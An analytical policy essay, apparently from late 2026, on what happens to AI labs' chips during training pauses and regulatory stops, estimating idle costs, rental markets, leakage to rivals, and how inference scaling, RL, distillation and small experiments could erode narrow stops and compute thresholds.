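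When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked where this compute would go. He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and chips on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought someone at the company would expose such a trick, because Amodei had committed himself so publicly. That may be too optimistic. Moving chips to post-training would not contradict anything Amodei announced, so there might be nothing for a whistleblower to expose.

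Világgazdaság expects the slowdown to help Anthropic's finances, because the company could focus more on earning revenue from the models it already has. That would be the harmless kind of reallocation, but the article presents it as a possibility for investors to consider and gives no evidence that Anthropic had moved any chips.

Anthropic disclosed more about its staff than about its chips. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the employees the company moved to safety and security work came from teams working on RL, pretraining and inference. Moving them probably slows capability research somewhat, however the chips are used. The size of the slowdown depends partly on how well AI agents can replace these employees, and those agents run on the same fleet.

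| Stop | Who decided | What stopped | What it left free | What the company disclosed about chips | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12–30 June | US Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to all customers | Customer access to two models | All other Anthropic models; training | Nothing | Commerce lifted the controls, and access returned from 1 July |
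| OpenAI's August measures | OpenAI | RL on models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest RL run, until 28 August; many Astra workloads | Smaller runs and evaluations; customer service | Safety work moved to secure systems first; monitoring adds about 20% to the inference it covers | OpenAI restarted work in stages, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's broader stop, 20 September – 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Weaker models; apparently customer service | Large-scale red-teaming, in an unknown amount | OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed, but abandoned one model |
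| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November to January | Anthropic | The start of one run | Existing and new products; smaller-scale research | Nothing, though it disclosed staff moves | Due to start in January 2027 at the earliest |

### Documented moves and likely ones

The only uses of compute that OpenAI disclosed in connection with its stops were protective ones, namely safety research, monitoring and red-teaming. This does not show that the freed chips went mainly to such work, because a laboratory that has just paused training for safety reasons has an obvious motive to mention the chips it gave to safety and no motive to mention those it gave to the next model. The absence of reports about capability research is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

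The companies' incentives suggest that they kept most of the chips busy. They had already paid for them, and both continued some research throughout. But incentives do not reveal how a laboratory divided the chips between its customers and its researchers, and the effect of a stop depends on that division. If a stop frees F racks from capability work and a fraction a of them returns to other capability work, then

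net reduction in capability compute = F × (1 − a)

For the 25 racks in Q's class, the reduction is 20 racks if a is 0.2 and 5 racks if a is 0.8. Neither company published F or a for any of its stops. People who disagree about whether reallocation cancels the effect of a narrow stop can therefore each assume a value of a that supports their view, and nothing disclosed in 2026 contradicts either side.

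Even without that data, a was probably lower during OpenAI's September stop than in August, because the wider scope ruled out more of the obvious alternatives. A laboratory that may not train, test or run its best models with tools has to use the chips for weaker models, customers or exempt work. For Anthropic's delay, a could easily be close to 1, since nothing in the announcement prevented the company from using the reserved chips for RL on its newest finished models.

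### The slowdown proposals

The companies did not present their own stops as sufficient. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September, three days after the company released Astra. According to The Next Web, he argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

Amodei's September essay, published six days later, proposed that companies give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on these proposals, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from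 fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. In it, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the post included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

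None of the five elements of Amodei's plan governs how a company divides its chips. During the waiting period, or while the government blocked a model, the company would still decide how to use its compute. The plan would therefore make stops like Anthropic's compulsory, but it would not extend them to more of a company's compute.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was even more cautious. As Tech Trenches describes the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to show a federal judge in Washington an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the June order would almost certainly have failed that test. The department did not need a judge's approval in June, and its letter took effect the day it arrived.

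### Why an order would differ

Three of the four stops were voluntary, so the companies could choose when to stop. Anthropic postponed a run that it had not begun, so it had no half-trained model to abandon. OpenAI resumed as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs. A regulator acting on a bad test result could not wait for a convenient time, and its order might interrupt an expensive run partway through. The voluntary stops therefore probably understate how much work a laboratory would lose under an order. However, they may overstate the competitive disadvantage, because an order that applied to every laboratory would not let rivals gain ground.

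The companies' motives also differed. In September, OpenAI wanted to find the weaknesses in its systems before it restarted, so continuing the same training under another name would have defeated the purpose. A company that thinks an order is mistaken, as Anthropic did in June, has good reason to look for work the order does not cover. OpenAI's stops are good evidence that engineers can halt one class of work while the rest of a fleet keeps running, but poor evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

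In June, Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied, and went further than the letter required. That is encouraging for regulators, but this order was unusually easy to check because any customer could see whether Fable 5 responded. If the department had instead ordered Anthropic to stop training Fable 5's successor, customers could not have told whether it had complied, and the government would have needed inspectors or internal company records to find out.

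All four stops were also short. The June order lasted 18 days and the September stop at most 11, and Anthropic has so far announced a delay of only six weeks. Over such periods a laboratory may leave some chips idle, because moving a large job takes effort and the original work will soon resume. An order of six months or more would give it time to redesign its research plans around whatever the order permitted, sign up customers for the spare capacity, or rent the chips to another firm. Much more of the freed compute would then be put to other work than in any of the 2026 stops.

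## How easily chips move to other work, and what idleness costs

A stop on one model class leaves chips idle only if the laboratory has no other work for them. Engineers can usually move chips to another job within hours or days. Whether another job is available depends on what the stop permits and, if the laboratory has to look for outside users, on the market for rented compute.

### From one job to the next

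Most AI chips are general-purpose accelerators. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an H100 does this the same way for any model. To switch a chip to another job, engineers stop the current program, load another model into the chip's memory and start the new job. A scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips, automates much of this.

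Runway, a company that trains video-generation models, describes in *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) how it shares GPUs among its research teams. Each team has a reserved number, and a shared pool borrows whatever the teams aren't using. In one example, three teams have reserved 152 GPUs and are using 88, so the pool runs experiments and evaluations on the other 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, the scheduler evicts the jobs that borrowed them, and the team's job starts 20 to 30 minutes later. On a cluster like this, waiting jobs would fill a halted model's chips without any manager deciding to reallocate them. But the scheduler doesn't evict running jobs when someone reduces a team's quota, so if a regulator only cut the quota for Q, the current run might continue.

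Moving chips between research and serving customers takes longer, because Runway keeps the two on separate clusters. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) puts the time at 20 to 60 minutes for a node, which is a server that typically holds eight GPUs. The software has to clear the node, dismantle its setup and rebuild it on the other cluster. Runway does this daily because customer demand peaks at about 9 am Eastern time and can fall to less than half of that by evening, which frees chips for research overnight. If everything ran on one cluster, a transfer would only take a scheduling decision, but a runaway research job could then bring down the service that customers use.

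An hour is 0.3% of a two-week stop. A frontier fleet is harder to rearrange than Runway's, because it has hundreds of thousands of chips of several makes at many sites, and some of its jobs need tens of thousands of chips working in step. Size alone need not slow the move much, since engineers can rebuild many nodes at once, but security might. In August, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads off until engineers had moved them to safer environments. A laboratory that had never practised such moves would also lose more work than Runway, whose researchers expect interruptions and save their progress often. For a frontier laboratory, a few days seems a more realistic estimate than an hour.

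Chips used for reinforcement learning (RL) are probably the easiest to switch to serving customers, since most of them are already running a model. Patel and AJ explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that in one common method, a model can attempt a single question hundreds of times, and the chips generating those attempts do nearly the same work as chips serving customers. However, most of the simulated environments used in RL run on servers with ordinary processors and no GPUs, and those servers would be little help in serving a large model.

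Lamba and Kamal (2026) report in *Minimize idle accelerators* that RL clusters also stand idle for 40 to 60% of the time, because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model wait for each other. Both work for Google Cloud, which addresses the problem by letting RL jobs take turns. When one job has to wait, the software copies its state from the GPUs into the server's main memory and loads a second job. In Google's own first benchmarks, this raised the share of time that chips spent working from about 40% to 70%.

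That is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it shows how a laboratory might make up for lost chips. Suppose that all 60 of the hypothetical laboratory's research racks did RL and were busy 40% of the time, doing 24 racks' worth of work. If an order took away 25 racks and the laboratory kept the remaining 35 busy 70% of the time, they would do 24.5 racks' worth. But a laboratory can make this gain only once, and one that already shares its chips well can't make it at all.

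### What holds chips in place

Chips move more easily from training to inference than the other way. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, and a slow connection to any group of them delays the rest. When a model answers a customer, only the chips that hold that copy of it need to communicate.

Training also takes more memory than running a model. Running commonly takes two bytes per parameter, while a standard training method takes about 16, because the program also stores a more precise copy of each parameter and a record of its recent changes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters needs at least 25 H100s to run and at least 200 to train, not counting working space. Chips in small, poorly connected groups could serve such a model to customers but could not train it at a useful speed.

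Some hardware is specialised. AMD is targeting the inference market in particular and plans to combine its servers with those of Cerebras, according to The Standard's *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*. A halt to training would hardly affect chips that a laboratory bought for inference, and a ban on serving one model would leave those chips free to serve another.

Differences between makers' chips used to be a serious obstacle to moving work, and Anthropic spent years on software that spreads work over several types of chip. In July, its co-founder Tom Brown said that Claude had set up AMD's servers by itself over a weekend. The claim was partly advertising, since he made it at an AMD event a day after the two companies announced a large chip deal that includes an investment in Anthropic. If it is even roughly true, AI systems are removing one of the main technical limits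 on reallocation.

Location is a harder limit to get around. ARPU compares the industry to a power grid, where one city can have a blackout while the next state has electricity to spare. A company with free chips in one place and configuration may still be short of the kind it needs elsewhere. Electricity is also scarce. Amazon has billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, partly because it lacks the power to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. A halted rack already has power and cooling, so it is more useful to another company than a chip in a warehouse.

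Contracts restrict a laboratory's spending more than its use of the chips. A laboratory that rents chips pays for them whether or not it uses them, often for years. Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* describes how CoreWeave, the largest neocloud (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips), borrows against its customers' multi-year commitments. Some newer contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic and Google can cancel their leases from SpaceX on 90 days' notice once an initial period is over, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. Even under those terms, a laboratory that gave notice at the start of a six-week stop would pay for the chips throughout it.

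### The share that stands idle

The amount of idleness that a stop causes follows from a simple formula:

idle share = restricted share × (1 − share absorbed elsewhere)

The restricted share is the fraction of the fleet whose work the order halts, and the absorbed share is the fraction of those chips that is moved to other work, inside or outside the laboratory. If an order restricts 30% of a fleet and other work absorbs 90% of those chips, 3% of the fleet is idle. The idle share rises to 15% if other work absorbs half of the restricted chips, and to 30% if it absorbs none.

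Any new use of a chip counts as absorption in this sense, whether the chip moves from Q to Q's successor or to a hospital's translation service. A low idle share therefore means that a stop costs little in idle chips, but it doesn't show whether the stop works.

The formula also needs a measure of work done, because a laboratory can assign chips to a service that does not need them. Companies never run the chips that serve their customers at full capacity. Dorsey and Kafonek give the rule that the expected wait grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the chips are busy, so going from 90% to 95% busy doubles the wait. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory serves its paying customers with 27 racks that are 95% busy. If it adds the 25 racks from Q's class and no new customers arrive, all 52 will be busy only 49% of the time. The laboratory will have reallocated every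 rack and its customers will wait less, but about half the capacity will be idle.

Short stops also waste more capacity per day than long ones, though the total is small. If moving the chips takes two days and 90% of them are then put to other work, that work absorbs an average of 77% of their capacity over a two-week stop and 89% over six months. With 30% of the fleet restricted, an average of 6.9% of the fleet's capacity is idle during the short stop and 3.3% during the long one.

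### What a day of idleness costs

One way to price an idle day is to spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life:

cost per day = number of chips × price per chip ÷ (years of life × 365)

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), some companies think they should depreciate such chips over about three years, while others want a longer period. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives six years as the normal expectation. For 100,000 H100s, an idle day therefore costs $2.9 million in depreciation over a three-year life, or $1.4 million over six years.

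Newer chips cost more. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* cites a $1.52 billion order, from contracts Reuters examined, for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. If each system was a rack of 72 GPUs, a common configuration, that is about $48,000 per GPU, including its share of the rack. Leaving 100,000 of these GPUs idle for a day would cost $4.4 million if they last three years, or $2.2 million if they last six.

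These sums understate the loss because they divide up money the owner has already spent. A chip ages at much the same rate whether or not it is working. When it sits idle, the owner loses the value of the work it could have done, which rental prices roughly measure. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, so an owner with 100,000 idle H100s forgoes $5.6 million a day. For the same number of B200s, a Blackwell chip that rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, the loss is $13 million to $14 million a day. A smaller electricity bill offsets a little of this.

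The table applies the H100 rent to a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about the size of OpenAI's, when an order restricts 30% of it.

| Share absorbed elsewhere | Idle share of the fleet | Idle H100-equivalents | Rental value lost per day | Over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 51,000 | $2.9 million | $121 million |
| 50% | 15% | 255,000 | $14.4 million | $604 million |
| 0% | 30% | 510,000 | $28.8 million | $1.2 billion |

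Rent normally covers the building, the network, technical staff and interest on loans. It leaves out income from any product the laboratory has to withdraw, the pay of researchers who have nothing to run, and work lost when an order interrupts a job between saves. It also leaves out what a laboratory loses to competitors by finishing its next model six weeks late, which for a leading laboratory could easily exceed everything in the table. That loss occurs even if the absorbed share is 100%, so a laboratory may fight a stop that leaves none of its chips idle.

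### Who would use the freed chips

If an order halts Q but allows work on Q's successor, the laboratory's own researchers will probably take nearly all the freed chips. Outside demand matters when the order also covers the successor and the laboratory has to turn to customers or tenants.

For most of 2026, outside demand for chips was very strong. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that customers who had capacity refused to give it up. The hourly price of renting a Blackwell chip doubled between February and May, according to Semafor's *the future of ai is an ai futures market*. In October, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reported that even the old A100 cost 9% more to rent than in January.

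In November the market weakened. NOWnews, citing The Information, reports that a manager at an inference provider saw multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall by 30 to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had just agreed to leases of three to five years at up to 20% below the October average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy, although people with chips to sell had more reason to attend.

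The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some startups had committed to more servers than they could use. According to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, which relays the story, one well-known startup was reselling spare compute despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker had expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters whenever they weren't using them to train a new model, as a laboratory under a stop would do.

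The published price series do not agree with one another.

| What was for rent | Who measured it | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | October 2025 to March 2026 | Rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour |
| H100 | Ornn | First quarter of 2026 | Fell as much as 23% below its January level |
| B200 | Silicon Data | January to August 2026 | Rose from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80 an hour |
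| B200 | Ornn | January to October 2026 | Rose by 111% or 120% |
| B200, on demand | Ornn | 8 to 24 November 2026 | Fell by 8.8% |
| B300, a later Blackwell chip | Liquid Compute | End of October to November 2026 | Fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour |

Sources disagree partly because they measure different things. A one-year contract can become more expensive while hourly rents fall. But Silicon Data and Ornn give very different figures for the B200, and even the same data have been reported in two ways. The Russian article puts the rise in H200 rents since January at 143%. Asianet Newsable puts it at 160%, and gives 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and what steady depreciation would predict. Any estimate of an absorbed share from a rent index is therefore likely to have a wide margin of error.

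The fall in November may also have had little to do with demand. newmoney's *Τα data centers της Ασίας στρέφονται στην αμερικανική αγορά* reports that Asian data centres were offering spare capacity to Americans after new US export rules cut them off from their Chinese customers. World Journal adds that three index providers still saw fairly stable rents in early December, which would suggest that the chips were misallocated rather than unwanted. However, those indices draw mostly on neoclouds, while the largest cloud companies dominate total demand.

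Buyers were still complaining of shortages that month. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that lease and resell compute and were struggling to find enough. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* quotes an IT provider's technology chief, who warned customers not to assume they could replace lost capacity. But Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that growth in companies' AI spending had slowed sharply because prices had collapsed, even though companies were using AI much more.

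This evidence makes it likely that one laboratory could still have found users for most of the chips from a halted model class in December 2026, at a lower rent than in October. An estimate that other work would absorb about 90% of the chips looks plausible if the laboratory may use them for its own research, and optimistic if it may not.

Rents are poor evidence about the summer's pauses themselves. H200 rents did drop by about a quarter for a time after late May, but there is no evidence that the pauses caused it, and OpenAI's two weeks of spare capacity may never have reached the rental market. Share prices offer some evidence about longer slowdowns. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the Monday after Amodei's September essay, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% and those of three other chipmakers by 5 to 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose.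 The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the big cloud companies would stop building and "just digest what they have". On his reading, a slowdown hurts the companies that sell new chips, while the chips already in place keep earning money. The share prices are only weak support for him, because oil prices and bond yields were also unsettling the market that day.

### When a rival rents the chips

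Some of the outside users would be other AI laboratories. If a laboratory that has stopped work on Q rents its chips to a rival, and the rival trains a similar model on them, the dangerous work has moved to another company. The commercial channels for this leakage already exist. The Daily Upside reports that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, took in $7.6 billion from its AI unit in one quarter, mostly by renting compute to Anthropic, Google and others. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) reports that Meta plans to sell its excess compute to competitors. ARPU quotes the view that offers for compute are now so high that renting it out can sometimes be worth more than using it.

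An owner could also sell the chips outright. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened in July. Compute is still far from being a commodity like oil. Deutsche Börse launched an exchange for cloud computing in 2014, but it closed two years later, partly because its founders found ordinary processors too hard to standardise. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* describes it as an open question whether GPUs are interchangeable enough for a futures market, and regulators have yet to approve one. A laboratory with a few large clusters to rent out doesn't need a futures market, however, because a single tenant would be enough.

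To include leakage, the earlier formula for the net reduction in capability compute needs another term:

net reduction across the industry = F × (1 − a − b × c)

As before, F is the number of racks that the stop frees, a is the fraction of them that returns to capability work in the same laboratory, b is the fraction that goes to rivals, and c is the fraction of those that the rivals use for capability work. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory rents all 25 racks from Q's class to a rival that also puts 60% of its compute into capability research. Then F is 25, a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0.6, so the industry's capability compute falls by 10 racks instead of 25, even though the laboratory has fully complied with the order.

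Rivals can gain from a slowdown without renting any chips. The analyst Dan Ives argued in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Luria thinks laboratories will slow down only if everyone does. He overstates this, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed work without an agreement that everyone would, but the delays were short.

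A rule for the whole industry deals with most of this. If no frontier laboratory may train a model like Q, a rival cannot use extra chips for that work, and neither firm gains on the other. Compute could still leak to companies that are outside the country or too small for the rule to cover. The Asian data centres are an example of how quickly operators look for new customers after a government shuts out the old ones. Within weeks of losing their Chinese customers, they were approaching buyers across the Pacific, according to Ronit Jain of Liquid Compute. He would not name any of them, and his company makes its money from such trades.

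But the same rule makes it harder to find other work for the freed chips. One laboratory with 25 spare racks can count on rivals to want them. If every laboratory had to halt all its frontier work at once, each would need new work for 60 of its 100 racks, and its rivals would be looking for customers too. To keep all those racks busy serving customers, the industry would have to increase that work from 34 racks per laboratory to 94, or 2.8 times as much. If customers' total spending stayed the same as prices fell, that would take a price cut of 64%. In 2026 spending on AI slowed as prices dropped, so the necessary cut might well be deeper, and some owners would turn chips off rather than sell at that price. An industry-wide stop would prevent more of the dangerous work than a stop at one laboratory, but it would also leave a larger share of the chips idle.

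## How far capability can advance during a partial stop, and after any stop

Chips that stay busy during a stop may or may not bring the next dangerous model closer, depending on what a laboratory can achieve with them while an order forbids the main training run. It could give finished models more computation per task, run RL on an older model, distil a stronger model into a weaker one, test better training methods in small experiments, or use its existing models for AI research. A narrow stop fails if these substitutes yield about as much as the forbidden run would have in the same time.

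### More computation per task

A model can use more compute at inference while its parameters stay the same. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or it can attempt a task many times, after which a program picks the best attempt or the most common answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives from theory a pattern already observed in experiments, in which accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each further gain of, say, five percentage points therefore takes several times as much compute as the one before.

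Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference scaling at deployment from inference scaling during training. At deployment, the extra computation improves one answer and must be repeated for the next question. During training, the developer uses the extra computation to produce better answers and then trains a model on them, so the improvement becomes part of the model.

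Ord reports that using ten times as much inference at deployment can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. For example, he says a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. That 1,000-fold difference in pretraining is within his range, since four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining.

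In the hypothetical laboratory, 34 racks serve customers. If the 25 racks from Q's class joined them and every task got an equal share, each task would get 1.7 times as much computation, equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much pretraining. But if the laboratory gave all 25 racks to 1% of the tasks, each of those tasks would get about 75 times as much computation, equivalent to 8 to 75 times as much pretraining. Extra inference is therefore most worrying when someone cares about a few hard problems, such as breaking into one particular network. It helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

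A laboratory could do this without any stop, by taking a few racks from other work. A stop means that using those racks displaces less other work, but it doesn't make anything newly possible.

None of this computation counts towards a training-compute threshold. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained in long reasoning, or capability tests that assume a large inference budget. He would also keep the existing thresholds, because large models benefit from extra inference too and the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

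### Reinforcement learning on an older model

GPT-5 is the best-known case of a laboratory advancing without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning). New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

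A cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would probably not have prevented GPT-5. A cap that also covered experiments might still have slowed OpenAI down, because developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Epoch AI counts only the final training run.

Such rapid gains could not last indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and continuing to grow as fast would then require a much larger total budget. Ord points to xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, roughly 10^26 FLOP, without a significant improvement. Both assessments date from autumn 2025. OpenAI evidently still expected gains from RL in August 2026, when it was planning its largest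 frontier RL run.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes these diminishing returns with a curve:

gain = (A − R₀) × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the model's success rate before RL, A is the highest rate the method can reach, C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 40%, its ceiling is 80% and B is 1. It reaches 60% at C_mid, about 76% with ten times as much compute and just under 80% with a hundred times as much. The freed racks would help greatly at the start of that curve and hardly at all near the end. To go beyond 80%, the laboratory would have to do research to find a method with a higher ceiling.

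Chips may not be the main constraint. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equivalent to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A quarter of a fleet the size of OpenAI's supplies that many chip-hours in about 15 minutes, although nobody could finish the run that quickly. A lab with that much hardware is more likely to run short of good tasks, reliable graders and researchers who know how to use them than of chips.

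RL compute counts towards California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it can be too small to matter. If RL adds 3.75% to pretraining compute, a model crosses the threshold only if pretraining took at least 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Other fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to a study cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). It is also too widespread for regulators to track.

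The position in Europe is less clear. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute covers what makes reasoning models capable, unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. Ord thinks inference during training does count, but notes that oversight begins only when a developer places the model on the EU market. A lab could therefore make its internal models much more capable before anyone outside knew.

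### Copying ability from a stronger model

Distillation takes little compute because the smaller model (the student) trains on answers from the larger one (the teacher) instead of discovering how to solve the problems by trial and error. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student scored 86% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7% and, according to the paper, required nearly 60,000 times as much training compute.

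That ratio makes distillation look as if it needs far less compute than it does. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the larger would have needed at most about 29 times as much compute. The paper's figure therefore almost certainly leaves out the compute used to pretrain the student and to build the teacher. A high score in competition mathematics doesn't mean that the student matches the larger model at anything else.

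But a laboratory under a stop has already paid for the teacher and for many possible students, so only the cost of the last step matters, and that cost is small. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) adds that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, RL usually achieves less than distillation and costs substantially more. Ansari describes how a developer could use distillation to avoid a threshold by training a teacher above it, never releasing the teacher, and selling a student below it. The student would exceed the threshold only if the rule also counted the teacher's compute, as Aguirre's plan does.

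Distillation transfers an ability that some model already has and usually doesn't create a new one. It therefore matters most to a class stop when Q itself can be the teacher. An order that covers models derived from Q prevents this. The laboratory could still distil its other models, but the students would seldom surpass them.

The exception is a cycle in which each model is used to train a better one. Ord explains this with AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It searched through thousands of possible positions to choose better moves than its initial guesses. It then trained itself to predict those moves without the search, which improved its initial guesses, and repeated the process. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and it kept improving for 40 days.

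If the same cycle worked for language models, a laboratory could use freed inference capacity to make lasting capability gains without a large pretraining run. In October 2025, Ord wrote that laboratories had not visibly succeeded at this, which he took as a reason for doubt. Most useful tasks lack the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has. Mathematics and programming come closest, and he thinks the method might work there but not elsewhere.

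### Small experiments and better methods

Many of the experiments that improve training methods are small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Nine used almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, and California's threshold is 2.5 million times that amount.

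Barnett's figures cover only published pretraining methods. They leave out failed experiments and much of the work needed to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model. Among experiments that used a significant amount of compute, the compute required rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median in 2028 would be 10^24 FLOP. A cap on experiments might therefore begin to matter, even though the same cap would have had little effect in the past.

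*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason to think that a compute limit would slow this work. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. They estimate that moving from the LSTM, an older design, to the early transformer increased efficiency 352-fold at 2023 compute levels, but that all the innovations they tested together increased it only about 8-fold in a very small model.

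Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because a method can take little compute to invent and still be of much use only in a large model. During a stop, a laboratory could discover such a method with a few racks but would benefit little until it could train a large model again. It might not even recognise the discovery, since a method that looks mediocre in small tests can become valuable at scale. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress for these reasons. However, their models had at most 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models are extrapolations.

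*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts more weight on improvements that work at any scale. It cites DeepSeek-V3, which approached the frontier despite restrictions on the company's hardware, as evidence that even strict controls would not be enough to stifle progress. But training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it provides little evidence of how far a laboratory could get with small runs alone.

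### AI systems as researchers

A laboratory can also use the freed racks to run models that write code, propose experiments and analyse the results. Scher and Thiergart expect this to matter early, because better training methods come mostly from ordinary research and engineering. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a model that can automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm, because it could improve training methods rapidly through inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running a copy takes only a few.

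There is little good public evidence of how much AI research assistants speed up progress. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of machine work for each day of a researcher's work measures how much the machines did, and the company might have made much less than three times the progress. The assistants also need chips to run the experiments they propose. Adding assistants could help considerably if the order leaves plenty of chips for experiments, but if it restricts experiments too, they may soon have little to do except improve code and generate data.

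Training-compute thresholds do not cover this work, but waiting periods for new models, like the ones Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose, cover it directly for models still within the period.

### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed cap permits more capable models each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

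years until the smaller run matches the larger = log(larger FLOP ÷ smaller FLOP) ÷ log(r)

A run of 10^25 FLOP can match an earlier run of 10^26 once the compute needed for a given capability has fallen tenfold. This takes about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold each year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold. A laboratory could then stay under the European threshold while training a model that would once have required crossing the Californian one.

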